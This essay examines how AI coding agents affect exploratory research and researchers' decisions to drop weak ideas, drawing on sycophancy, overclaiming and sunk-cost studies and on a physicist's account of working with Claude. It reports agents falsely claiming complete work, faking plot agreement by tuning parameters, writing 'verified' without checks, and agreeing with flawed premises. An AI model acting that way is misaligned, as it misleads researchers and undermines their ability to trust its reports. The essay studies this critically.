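# AI agents as prototyping partners in exploratory research, and the human decision to drop an idea

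## Why cheap prototypes make dropping ideas the harder decision

Exploratory research is the stage at which nobody yet knows which question or method is worth a full study. Much of it relies on prototypes, which are small, cheap, disposable versions of an experiment, built to learn whether an idea deserves more work. For example, a chemist might run a reaction once in a vial before planning a series, or a sociologist might try a draft questionnaire on ten acquaintances. A prototype that exposes a poor idea is useful only if the researcher then drops the idea.

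AI agents now do a good deal of this building. An agent is a language model that can run code, use files and tools, and carry out many steps without human intervention. Its scaffold is the software around the model that supplies the tools, memory and instructions. When a researcher describes an idea and asks for a prototype, the agent typically reads the data files and any notes, writes a program and runs it. If the run fails, the model uses the error message to edit the code and tries again, repeating this until the program finishes. The agent then writes a report on what it did and found. Few users follow each step, and Yang, He and colleagues (2026) observe in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that the report therefore often becomes the primary account of the work.

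When a prototype took a month, researchers ran out of time for many ideas and never had to judge them. When a prototype takes an hour, that limit is gone. A researcher may face ten results in a day, each from a small test, and can plausibly argue for retrying every disappointing one because another try takes so little time and effort.

### Keeping a bad idea and dropping a good one

Suppose a researcher suspects that a beehive's hum changes in the week before the colony swarms. She has recordings of twelve hives from last summer, six of which swarmed. An agent writes a program that guesses from each recording whether the hive swarmed. Before the test, she writes down that she will drop the idea unless the program gets at least nine of the twelve right. A condition like this, set before the test, is a stopping rule.

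If the hum carries no information, the program does no better than a coin toss, but it will still be right about nine or more of the twelve hives about 7% of the time. She would then have a wrongly kept idea, a bad one she keeps working on because its test results make it look better than it is. If the hum does carry information, and the program would be right about three hives in four over the long run, it will still fall short of nine in a test of twelve about 35% of the time. She would then have a wrongly dropped idea, a good one she gave up after a test too weak to tell. Raising the bar to ten cuts the risk of keeping a worthless idea to about 2%, but she would then drop the good one 61% of the time. Only testing more hives would lower both risks, and the prototype is cheap because it uses so few.

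Repair changes these numbers a great deal. Suppose the first run gets seven right, and the agent tries another frequency band, then a longer stretch of sound, then leaves out a noisy recording. If it tries ten versions and their results are independent, a worthless idea has a 53% chance of passing at least once. (Versions that share the same twelve recordings are not independent, so the real figure is lower, but it still rises with the number of versions.) Suppose also that one in ten of her ideas is good. The chance that an idea is good is then about one in two if it passes the single planned test, but about one in six if the best of ten versions passes. The agent's report could say "the program identified nine of twelve hives correctly" in both cases. Trying many versions of an analysis and reporting one that gives the wanted result has long been called specification search.

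Some repairs by the agent are worthwhile. If the first run scored seven because the program had matched the recordings to the wrong hives, fixing that saves a good idea. A low score can come from broken code or a bad idea, and the score alone doesn't show which. Wrongly dropping an idea is also harder to discover than wrongly keeping one, because people rarely return to ideas they have dropped, while an idea they keep continues to take up time and may eventually fail a larger test.

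### Where the agreement comes from

Several habits of current agents make people more likely to keep an idea. One is sycophancy, a model's tendency to say what the user seems to want to hear, at the expense of accuracy. Early writing on AI safety often used the word to suggest strategy or deceit, but Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, find that recent research largely treats sycophancy as a pattern in a model's output, whatever its cause. They reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviour by whether it concerns the user's position or the user as a person, and by whether it is open or implicit. Open agreement with a checkable mistake was covered in 44 of the papers. Only 11 covered a model that carries on without correcting a flawed premise, which is the form that matters most when somebody asks an agent to build something. Of 106 experts they surveyed, 94.3%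 agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, though they disagreed a good deal about which behaviours count.

Nature's news article *AI chatbots are sycophants* (October 2025) describes an experiment on flawed premises in mathematics. Researchers altered 504 competition problems so that each statement contained a subtle error, then asked four models for proofs. GPT-5 missed the error and "proved" the flawed statement 29% of the time, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so 70% of the time. Those models are now old, so the rates should not be taken as current. DeepSeek's sycophantic answers fell by 34% when the prompt asked it to check the statement before proving it, but a request to build a prototype usually contains no such instruction.

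The standard explanation for sycophancy is that models are trained on human approval. After a model has learned to predict text, developers commonly train it further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They show people pairs of the model's answers, ask which is better, fit a reward function to those choices, and train the model to produce answers with a high reward. If raters like to hear that they are right, the model is rewarded for agreeing. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes the best-known evidence, an analysis of preference data from Anthropic in which matching the user's views was among the most predictive features of what people preferred. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* covers a study whose participants preferred sycophantic models even when the advice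 was bad.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this kind of training makes sycophancy worse. In the idealised case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. Agreement with a false belief therefore becomes more common exactly when e^(βr) is larger, on average, for agreeing answers than for correcting ones. If a model endorses a user's false belief 40% of the time, and every agreeing answer earns one unit more reward than every correcting answer, training with β = 1 raises the rate to 64%. The same training would raise a rate of 1% to less than 3%. The effect is small when the model already gives nearly the same answer whatever the user believes, which is seldom the case for an untested research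 idea.

Researchers now dispute how much of the sycophancy in actual models comes from preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy benchmarks on three open models, using copies that the developers had released after each stage of training. Preference training raised the score in only 4 of the 9 comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Most of the sycophancy was already there after the preceding stage, in which the model learns from example prompts and answers. In one model, the largest late jump on the opinion benchmark, from 81.8% to 93.5%, came after preference training, in a final stage that rewards checkable answers. The models are small (3 to 8 billion parameters), and the leading laboratories may train theirs differently. The result is compatible with the mathematics of Shapira and colleagues, who give a condition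 under which preference training amplifies agreement but do not show that it always holds. But the result is evidence against attributing all sycophancy to raters' vanity, and it suggests that changing the rating stage alone would leave much of the problem in place.

### Reports of success

An agent can also mislead a user who has expressed no view. Overclaiming means reporting a result as achieved or checked when the evidence does not show it. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured a narrow version of this by comparing the claims in an agent's final response with the record of its actions, which requires no guess about intent. The study gave twelve models five file-review tasks, all small enough for the model to take in every file. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. Of those incomplete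 runs, 80.4% were misleading because the response claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file. In the beehive case, this would be like an agent opening eight recordings and reporting on "all twelve recordings".

Agents' reports from ordinary work look somewhat better, though not reassuring. In the study of coding agents by Yang and colleagues, 37% of 435 reports from real sessions with developers contained at least one false or unsupported claim. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents conceded were wrong after users challenged them, 69% overstated the success of the task. One agent, asked to repair a database that was missing its tables, added code to create them and announced that the tables would now exist. The user discovered that the problem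 remained only by restarting the server and getting the same errors. The new code had discarded every command it received because each began with a comment. Scientific tasks show the same pattern. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that 641 of 849 failed runs of scientific workflows in one scaffold ended with a message that the work was complete.

Yang's team also built a detector to catch such claims automatically by comparing a report with the record of the work. It scored 93% on a measure that weighs faithful and unfaithful reports equally. Agents do not always oversell, however. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), they gave up marketable claims in favour of negative results.

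The habit of repair is harder to catch, because every statement in the report may be true. A coding agent usually works until the program runs and its checks pass, so it responds to a failure by editing the code. That suits software development, where somebody has already decided that the program should exist. In exploratory research, the failure may itself be the finding. The right response is then to backtrack, which means returning to an earlier choice and trying a different approach, but nothing in the cycle of running and editing prompts this. Asking an agent to "get the swarming predictor working" also implies that such a predictor is possible.

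### People hold on too

This matters because researchers don't readily drop bad ideas when left to themselves. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) asked students to imagine that they ran an airline company and could spend a last million dollars on a plane invisible to radar, when a rival was already selling a better one. In one version, the company had put $10 million into the project and finished 90% of it, and 41 of 48 students chose to go on. In the other, the sum at stake and the rival's advantage were the same, but the project was only an employee's suggestion, and 10 of 60 chose to spend the money. When the experiment was repeated, students who had the unfinished project also gave the plane a better chance of financial success, 41 out of 100 against 34 for the other students, so past spending affected how they judged the evidence as well as what they chose.

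They also tested the effect with real money. A university theatre randomly charged its first 60 season-ticket buyers $15, $13 or $8. Over the first five plays, those who paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, against 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. The difference had disappeared by the second half of the season. Each group had fewer than 20 people, so this result is weaker evidence than the questionnaire.

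A related finding has replicated less well. Barry Staw reported in 1976 that business students put more money into a failing investment when they felt responsible for choosing it. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek and colleagues, 2021) found no such effect among 365 participants, who invested more in the more promising projects. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support. The effect of past spending seems safer to rely on, and it extends to time. *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money* (Petrov, Chan and colleagues, 2023) presented scenarios to 821 people. Hours already spent influenced their choice between projects to work on, as did money, although money had more influence in a scenario about tickets.

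A prototype that took an hour should be easier to give up than one that took a month. The closest direct test comes from engineering design. In *Role of Sunk Cost in Engineering Idea Generation*, Viswanathan and Linsey (2013) had students invent paper clips and build them from either steel wire, which is quick to work with, or moulded plastic, which is slow. Viswanathan's thesis reports that 110 students took part in five groups, and that ideas were less novel in the plastic group than in the wire group. The difference was modest (p < 0.04 for the models they built, 0.08 for their sketches), and the variety of the sketched ideas did not differ between the two. The experiment measured how widely designers explored ideas, which is not quite the same as whether they would abandon a given design. Still, the novelty result is consistent with the expectation, and the published paper recommends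 building early models from whatever takes the least time and effort.

Agents help researchers follow that advice up to a point, because they make prototypes quick to build. But a researcher may have been attached to the idea for years before any code existed. Thirty one-hour repairs can also take up most of a working week without anyone having decided to spend that long on the idea.

### Two reasons to leave the decision with a person

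One argument for having a person decide when to drop an idea is that people have better research taste than models. Research taste is what researchers call the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth pursuing before their results are known. The argument may hold for some kinds of choices but not others, and it may stop being true as models improve. Researchers can test it by giving people and models the same set of experiments to choose from. The sunk-cost experiments are a reason not to assume it is true without testing.

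The other argument is that the person owns the goal and is responsible for the result. In the beehive case, whether nine out of twelve is a sensible bar depends on how much harm a missed swarm or a false alarm would do to a beekeeper, and on how many other ideas are waiting. The researcher weighs these according to her own priorities. This argument would still hold if a model predicted experimental results better than she does. If its estimate were one chance in six, she might reasonably continue because a working predictor would be valuable enough to justify the risk, or drop the idea because she no longer cares about bees. She does not have to make every decision herself, but can set the stopping rule and let the agent apply it, as long as the agent cannot change the rule or the test partway through.

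## How researchers test many ideas quickly with coding agents

Once the researcher has fixed the rule and the test, she can leave most of the remaining work to the agent. She writes a brief of a few paragraphs, gives the agent a fresh folder, and lets it run while she does something else. The agent returns a report with its code, so anyone can rerun the experiment. She then judges the idea.

In *Code research projects with async coding agents like Claude Code and Codex*, Willison (2025) described starting two or three code research projects a day. Willison is a programmer, and most of his questions were about software. He kept each project in its own folder in a dedicated online code repository, and had thirteen projects after two weeks. The repository held nothing sensitive, so he could give the agents full internet access and let them install software and download data freely. He usually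 checked back on a project after about ten minutes.

In one brief, Willison asked for a speed test of a library that converts Markdown, a simple text format, into web pages. He named only that library. The agent found six rivals, wrote and ran the benchmark, and charted the results. The library he had named was the fastest, and the slowest took 52 times as long. In another brief, which he typed on his phone, he asked for several ways to suggest tags for old blog posts. The agent produced seven programs, four files of results and a detailed report, but not the web page he had also asked for.

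Neither of Willison's briefs set a result that would make him drop the idea. That hardly matters for idle curiosity, and he admits that he did not review the reports in great detail. He calls them "slop", his word for AI-generated content that people publish without reviewing it. Anyone who plans to spend the next month on an idea because of such a report needs a stricter procedure.

### What a success or a failure shows

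Willison argues that a model's mistakes matter less in this kind of work because running the code exposes them. If an agent gets something to work, that shows it can be done, but a failed attempt does not show that it is impossible.

One of Willison's own projects illustrates the second point. He wanted the Markdown library, which is partly written in C, to run inside Pyodide, a version of Python built for web browsers. The first attempt failed because the agent had no internet access. On the second, the agent stopped halfway and reported that a necessary compiling step would take too long. Willison told it to continue however long it took. It then reported that the library relied on a component that Pyodide lacks, so he asked whether it could rewrite the library to work without that component, and it did.

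If he had accepted any of these failures, he would have dropped a workable idea. Agents are better known for patching an idea for too long, but this one stopped too early, and he insisted on continuing. He had grounds to insist because the reason given for each failure concerned a single obstacle and didn't show that the idea itself was unworkable.

The other half of his argument, that working code proves the point, holds for questions such as "can this library run in Pyodide?" It is much weaker when the answer is a measurement. A program that runs and predicts something correctly nine times in ten may do so because the test was too easy.

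Theoretical neuroscientists express ideas about the brain as equations, turn the equations into code and compare the output with data. The Transmitter's *Models at the speed of thought*, an essay by the neuroscientist DePasquale with comments from colleagues, starts from Larry Abbott's old argument that theorists can devise and reject models far faster than anyone can run experiments. In practice, the programming took months, so many ideas were never coded and theorists favoured models that were simple enough to code quickly. Now a theorist can describe the assumptions, the data and the fitting procedure to a coding agent and have working code in days. DePasquale expects many of the extra ideas to fail and welcomes this, because he thinks most ideas should fail.

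Some of the commentators are less sure. One warns that models regularly write code that appears to test the theorist's idea but contains errors or assumptions that do not show in the output. Another writes that language models "will let you flesh out any idea, regardless of merit", and recommends asking them for sceptical criticism or taking the supposed breakthrough to an honest colleague. These are impressions rather than counts, but they fit the rates of false reporting that Yang and colleagues measured among coding agents.

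Faster modelling leads to faster rejection only if someone has decided what would count against the model. DePasquale recalls that after the spectroscope arrived in the 1860s, scientists proposed many new elements based on the lines they saw in light. Helium turned out to be real, but coronium did not, and physicists and chemists needed decades to explain the genuine observation behind it without a new element.

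### One idea from brief to verdict

An invented example shows how to do this. A soil scientist wonders whether a phone photograph of bare soil can show that a field is low in organic carbon, which would save farmers a laboratory test. He has 600 photographs from 60 farms, ten from each, with a laboratory measurement for every one. About half are low. Before anything else, he moves the photographs from ten of the farms to a place that the agent cannot reach. He then writes the brief:

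> The folder holds 500 photographs of soil from 50 farms and a table of carbon measurements. Build the simplest program that could tell low-carbon soil from the rest, and save it so I can run it on new photographs. Stop after two hours, even if you haven't finished. In the report, give the score of every version you tried, list any photographs you left out, and state what you did not check. Work only in this folder.

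He writes the stopping rule in his own notes, with the date. He will drop the idea unless the program is right about at least 70 of the 100 photographs he has held back. He thinks a farmer would want the laboratory test anyway if the program scored lower. He allows one repair, and only for a fault he would have fixed whatever the score. If the two hours run out before the program works, he will record the idea as untested, because unfinished code is not evidence against it.

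A hundred photographs are less of an improvement over the twelve beehives in the earlier example than the counts suggest. Photographs from one farm share the same soil and often the same weather, so the program tends to get them right or wrong together. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent observations by dividing the actual number by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With ten photographs per farm and a correlation of 0.3, the 100 photographs carry about as much information as 27 independent ones.

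That raises both risks. A program that is right 80% of the time in the long run would miss the bar less than 1% of the time with 100 independent photographs, but about 10% of the time with the equivalent of 27. A program that is right 60% of the time, which is too low to be useful, would pass about 15% of the time with the equivalent of 27, compared with 2 or 3% with 100. Photographs from more farms would help him more than extra photographs of the same farms.

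The agent finishes in 50 minutes and reports that its best version is right 91% of the time. He runs that version on the photographs he held back, and it gets 58 right. Both numbers are correct. The agent had picked its test photographs at random from the folder, so nearly every farm in the test was also in the training data. The program could score well by recognising a farm and matching it to whether that farm's soil was poor. This does not help on a farm outside the training data, which is the only case a farmer cares about.

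He looks through the errors and finds that the program could not open eight of the photographs and counted them as wrong. He had allowed himself to repair this kind of fault, but he doesn't need to. Even if the program got all eight right, the total would be 66, and under the rule he would still drop the idea.

The agent ends its report by suggesting that he correct the colours for the light, use a larger image model, or leave out pictures taken at dusk. Any of these might work, but he has now seen the results for the ten farms. If he keeps trying new versions on them until one reaches 70, he is doing a specification search. A fair second test would need new farms, which means driving, digging and laboratory fees. He decides that the idea isn't worth that. He writes down the score, his reason for dropping the idea, and a note that he would reconsider if a colleague offered photographs with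 carbon measurements from farms elsewhere. The run has shown that one simple program fails on unfamiliar farms, but a photograph of soil may still contain information about carbon.

Feng and Liu (2026), in *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching*, give a name to this way of working, after "vibe coding", the practice of describing a program in plain language and accepting whatever code the model writes. They divide it into a loop of five steps. The researcher instructs, the agent executes the task and presents the results, and the researcher evaluates them and redirects the work. The agent's two steps do not include asking whether anybody should do the task at all. That question arises only when the person instructs or evaluates, and Feng and Liu leave it to the person to decide after each round whether to proceed or backtrack. (In loops that keep or discard each change by an automatic score,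 a program takes over the evaluating too.)

They concede that the person slows the work down, but argue that this is worth it because a person may catch a flawed set-up or a badly framed question before later steps build on it. This is a conceptual framework that they have not tested. The soil scientist did catch such a flaw, but mainly because he had held back ten farms in advance. If he had only read the report, he might well have believed the 91% figure.

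### More hypotheses than anyone can test

The soil scientist's agent took less than an hour, and the next step would have taken him weeks. Many scientists also report that AI saves them time. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, combined about 15 million interactions with Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models and a survey of scientists. According to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026), the survey covered 637 active scientists in the United States and Britain, and those who reported a net time saving estimated it at just under seven hours a week on average. They spent most of that time on more research.

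Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, quotes Codreanu as saying that 89% of those who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of that time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours, a quarter is an hour and 45 minutes.

Hall also reports that 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. All of these figures are self-reported, and the researchers recruited people through online panels, which may have drawn in too many frequent AI users. Two of the three institutions also belong to a company that sells AI models.

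A backlog can grow because people have more ideas or because they drop fewer of them, and these figures do not separate the two causes. Either way, faster prototyping does little for an idea that needs an animal study or a field season to test it. Scientists will have to drop some of these hypotheses untested, or let them lapse without deciding to. Codreanu and colleagues also found that scientists reported a shift towards safer questions, so the ideas that lapse may be the more adventurous ones. *Conjecture Machines* (2026), by Google DeepMind researchers, names the validation of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question that agents raise for policymakers and science funders.

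### Raffel's higher bar

In computational fields, coding agents can do the whole project with less time and money, including testing the idea. In *How LLMs could be used to make research better, rather than worse*, Raffel (2026) describes giving a small Gemini model a basic description of some machine-learning experiments and a few pointers to documentation. The model wrote the scripts, debugged them and started the jobs. The work took fifteen minutes and cost less than a dollar, whereas he or a student would have needed a day or two.

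Raffel, who works in machine learning, expects this to produce a flood of mediocre papers, and proposes that the field respond by expecting more of each paper. Most projects end with results that are promising but not groundbreaking. When a project took a year, researchers understandably tried to publish such results anyway. If agents let them explore more ideas in parallel and in less time, they can drop the middling ones and wait for one that matters. He does not expect this change soon, but thinks an overload of submissions might force it.

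The proposal removes one of the main reasons for keeping a weak idea, which is that someone has already invested in it. It also has a drawback that Raffel does not discuss. If a laboratory tries twenty worthless ideas and each has a 5% chance of looking good by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look good. With a higher bar for publication, the laboratory would submit the lucky one. Readers would never hear of the other nineteen, and other laboratories might try them again. Demanding more impressive results makes this worse unless journals and conferences also demand stronger evidence, such as a repeat of the experiment on fresh data, and a record of what else the laboratory tried.

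Raffel's second proposal would help with part of this. Reviewers rarely have time to rebuild a method or rerun an experiment, and he suspects coding agents could do a reasonable job of both from the submitted paper. Rerunning would catch broken code and some lucky results, but it would not reveal the nineteen failures.

### Who chooses the research at AI companies

The companies that build the agents also use them more heavily than almost anyone, and two have published accounts of how they divide the work with them. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its Claude models match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that people are still better at picking problems worth working on, deciding which results to believe, and recognising when an approach will lead nowhere. In one project, agents designed every experiment and far outdid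 two human researchers, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

Anthropic also tested how well its models choose the next step. Its staff found 129 moments in real work sessions where a researcher had taken an unproductive detour. They showed a model only the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better suggestion. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, won 64%.

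Anthropic points out that the comparison favours the model, since every moment in the set is one where the person's choice had room for improvement. The result does not show that the model has better judgement in general, but it does suggest that a model could give a useful second opinion when a researcher is about to spend an afternoon on something unpromising, provided the researcher can tell when to ask.

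OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes a similar division of labour. The company writes that people still set research priorities and "judge which ideas and results to pursue". By mid-August, its agents were doing 3.1 working days of effort for every day of human labour, and each experimenter was running more experiments than at any time since January 2025, though the company's computing power had also grown. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

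OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share. This share is a poor measure of who decides, because a decision takes very few words. An agent could write a hundred pages of code and one sentence recommending that the team abandon the project, and the sentence might matter more. By November the agents needed less help with shorter work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that, according to OpenAI, they completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, and that the company still considers humans central to AI development.

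Both companies have reasons to describe their agents as powerful and their staff as in charge, so an outside view is useful. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, examined the agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), with access to the companies' most capable internal models. In a later summary, METR (2026) reports that the agents did significant engineering work and that, where progress was easy to verify, they completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They did significantly worse on challenges that required strategic judgement. These findings agree with the companies' accounts, but they describe last winter's models.

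Scientists outside these companies sometimes let AI models help choose their topics. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study by researchers who work at or with OpenAI, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Scientists exploring possible directions often asked the model to propose what to investigate. Once they were working on a specific research question, they typically supplied the idea themselves and asked the model to refine or evaluate it. A sycophantic answer does the most harm with this second kind of request, because the model is judging an idea that the user has presented as their own.

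## A physicist supervises Claude through a calculation

Experts are harder to mislead about work in their own field, but one physicist's account shows how much checking they may still need to do. Matthew Schwartz, a theoretical physicist at Harvard, spent the last two weeks of December 2025 producing a research paper with Claude Opus 4.5. He describes his rules in *Vibe Physics* (March 2026), a guest essay on Anthropic's website. He gave only text prompts to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and never edited a file himself or pasted in his own calculations. He could paste in work by GPT and Gemini models if he had obtained it with text prompts alone.

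The physicist had already asked the leading models to write the whole paper from a single prompt, and they all failed. He wanted to know whether he could succeed by guiding a model through a series of prompts, much as an adviser guides a student. So he chose the kind of problem he would give a second-year graduate student, where the methods are established and the adviser can check every step. He was confident he could do the calculation himself.

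### What Claude was calculating

When an electron and a positron collide at high energy, they can produce a spray of other particles. The C-parameter is a number that describes the shape of the spray. Schwartz (2026), in *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory*, defines it as C = 3(λ₁λ₂ + λ₂λ₃ + λ₃λ₁). The three λs describe how the momentum is shared among three perpendicular directions, and they add up to 1. C is 0 if all the particles travel along one line and 1 if they spread evenly in every direction.

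In the simplest case with a C above zero, three particles come out. Their momenta must cancel, so they lie in a plane. C is then at most 3/4, which it reaches when the particles have equal energies and fly apart at 120 degrees. A higher value needs a fourth particle. A calculation with only three particles therefore predicts that the distribution of C drops suddenly to zero at 3/4. Physicists call this edge a Sudakov shoulder.

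Adding a fourth particle to the calculation makes the prediction worse just above the edge. The new term grows roughly as aL², where L is the logarithm of the distance from the edge (suitably rescaled) and a is about 0.1, so the predicted curve goes to infinity as the distance shrinks to zero. Further corrections bring in higher powers of L. Resummation adds up the large terms from all of them at once. Keeping only the largest term of each correction turns aL² into 1 − e^(−aL²), which no longer goes to infinity. At C = 0.7525, for example, L² is about 25, and the curve is 2.5 times its height just below the edge under the first formula and 0.92 times that height under the second.

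Schwartz wanted a more precise version. That required a factorization formula, which splits the prediction into parts that physicists can calculate separately. One part describes the initial collision, three describe the narrow jets of particles it produces, and one describes the low-energy ("soft") radiation. Every later result in the paper depends on this formula.

### A draft in three days

Schwartz asked Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 for a plan, had them merge their best ideas, and got Claude to break the result into 102 tasks in seven stages. Claude wrote a summary file for each task so that it could look up the results later. Schwartz found this very helpful, but he still had to watch Claude. It declared the first stage finished after seven of its fourteen tasks, and admitted the mistake only when he pointed it out.

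Claude also got an old Fortran simulation program running. After several corrections, such as adding missing factors of two, Claude produced a plot in which the theory agreed with the simulation. By the end of the third day it had completed 65 tasks and written a 20-page draft with equations, plots and references. Schwartz thought the draft looked professional until he read it closely.

The paper took two weeks and more than 110 drafts. The physicist estimates that it would have taken one to two years with a second-year student, or three to five months on his own, and concludes that Claude made his research ten times faster. His figures imply a speedup of six to eleven times over working alone. No one repeated the project without Claude, so the speedup is an experienced physicist's guess.

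He praises Claude for revising tirelessly, doing algebra and calculus, writing code, and combining results from many papers. These strengths explain the speed of the work, but they also meant that its errors looked polished.

### How weak results came to look good

Some of the agreement in the plots was false because Claude had been adjusting parameters until the curves matched, instead of looking for the errors that made them differ. When Schwartz questioned one term, Claude admitted that it had only been masking the problem.

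The worst plot showed the prediction's uncertainty. Physicists estimate this by varying certain energy scales whose values are a matter of choice and seeing how far the curve moves. Schwartz had asked for a band that covered the variations for the collision, the jets and the soft radiation. Claude left out the collision variations because they looked too large, then adjusted the curve because it wasn't smooth enough. By then, Claude no longer found any errors when Schwartz asked it to double-check. He notes that the correct plot in the published paper looks similar to the faked one, so nobody could have told them apart by eye.

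A later draft had a more serious error in the factorization formula itself. Claude had copied part of the formula from a different physical system without adapting it. The formula looked natural, and Schwartz missed the error at first. He needed hours to confirm that the treatment of the jets was wrong. He then told Claude to derive that part from first principles, and Claude corrected the formula and the results that followed from it. The published paper uses jet functions that were new to the literature, so Claude could not have copied the right ones.

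Claude also wrote "verified" when it had not checked anything. Schwartz asked it to confirm that its formulas reduced to known results in a simpler limit, and it produced documents with coefficients that did not appear in the paper. Elsewhere, it had claimed that soft radiation raises C in proportion to its energy, but the relation is quadratic, and the published paper relies on this.

Pressing Claude harder did not always help. If Schwartz made it think about something for long enough, it would give the answer he seemed to want, justified or not. Willison, the programmer who would not accept his agent's excuses, could run the resulting program to see if it worked, but a formula that changes under pressure has to be checked some other way.

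### What caught the errors

The most useful checks were standard ones in the field. For example, the final prediction must not depend on an arbitrary energy scale that the physicist introduces, and it must agree with simpler calculations where those are valid. These checks work because their outcome doesn't depend on Claude's own judgment of the formula, and each one exposed errors in the equations or the code. Claude had not known which checks to run, but once Schwartz named one, Claude completed it in about five minutes, compared with perhaps two weeks for a student who had to learn how to do it.

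Schwartz also had GPT and Gemini check Claude's detailed calculations. The models caught one another's errors, and GPT solved the hardest integral when Claude could not. He took agreement among all three as a good sign, but found places where all three had missed the same terms. None could correctly apply a standard convention for removing infinities from such calculations or account for a leftover log(4π).

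Suppose each of three models overlooks a particular error one time in five. If they fail independently, all three will overlook it less than 1% of the time. If they learned the same bad habit from the same textbooks, all three may overlook it up to 20% of the time, and at 20% the second and third opinions add nothing.

Written rules helped a little, but Schwartz says they were not enough. In the file of standing instructions that Claude Code reads, he banned phrases such as "this becomes" when Claude was using them to skip steps, and required it to show the calculation or admit it did not know. He also repeated "check again" until Claude found nothing new, because it tended to stop after finding one error. Matt von Hippel, a former theoretical physicist who writes the blog 4gravitons, illustrates the limits of such instructions with his own Danish exam. A learner who misses a mistake on the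 first reading may well miss it on the fifth, and too much checking can lead him to "correct" sentences that were right.

In *The final few feet*, a sympathetic response to the essay, Duraisamy argues that Claude brought the work close to completion and that the rest took hours of expert verification, which no scaffold could yet replace for this problem. Duraisamy adds that gentle expert guidance can still speed up research a great deal, even when a model can't do the work alone.

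### Creative but without taste

Schwartz calls models "profoundly creative" and concludes that a lack of taste holds them back. He believes he acquired his own taste through long experience. As technical skill becomes easy to obtain, he expects the choice of problem to matter more than the ability to solve it.

Schwartz's project is weak evidence for this. He chose the problem himself, so the project did not test Claude's taste in problems. Most of the faults he found were in checking and honesty, although he also says Claude easily lost sight of the goal. His view of taste comes from wider experience, and he did not have people and models choose among the same experiments.

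Other physicists question the creativity too. Natelson (2026), in *AI and the practice of theoretical physics*, calls the claim "provocative". He thinks the tools work best in well-explored areas, and says a colleague found them much less effective on little-explored problems in higher dimensions. Chua (2026), in *Is 'vibe physics' the future?*, reports that Schwartz and Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind disagreed publicly at a physics conference that March, where they spoke one after the other. Ginsberg, giving his personal view, argued that models produce the consensus answer to a hard question, while the best physicists produce a different one. Both still predicted that AI may learn to ask good questions within the next decade.

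*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) offers broader evidence from 6,749 scientists who rated AI ideas based on their own papers. Reasoning models explored a wider range of ideas than other models, but none spontaneously proposed a null hypothesis (that an effect does not exist). An assistant that never raises this possibility is unlikely to suggest dropping an idea.

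If taste comes from experience, it also matters who gets the experience. Von Hippel argues that the main product of a student project is a trained student, so using a model that needs as much supervision as a student misses the point. Duraisamy worries that people who never struggle through a derivation will lack the intuition to check a model's work. They might also find it harder to recognise a hopeless project.

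### A problem he knew he could solve

Schwartz's paper is good evidence that Claude's work needed checking by an expert in December 2025. It is much weaker evidence about when to drop an idea, because he never faced that decision. He knew that the physics was understood in principle, so when the central formula turned out to be wrong, it made sense to fix it. In exploratory research, the same two weeks of errors could mean that the idea was bad, and he would have had no known answer to work towards. Claude's habit of adjusting parameters until theory and simulation agreed would also have done more damage there, because it would have removed a disagreement that might have counted against the idea.

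An anonymous commenter on Natelson's post asked how many problems Schwartz had tried before finding one that worked. It's a fair question. Schwartz himself makes a similar criticism of fully automated "AI scientists", whose operators, he says, run hundreds or thousands of trials and call the best one interesting. He explains that he deliberately chose a safe problem, which answers part of the question but not how many he tried.

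Natelson also notes that Schwartz is "not exactly unbiased". Schwartz's essay, in which he advises students to buy a $20 subscription, appeared on the website of the company that makes Claude, and he later became a visiting researcher there. These ties are a reason for caution about the tenfold speed-up and the forecasts, but there is less reason to doubt his report of the faked plots, because it reflects badly on the product.

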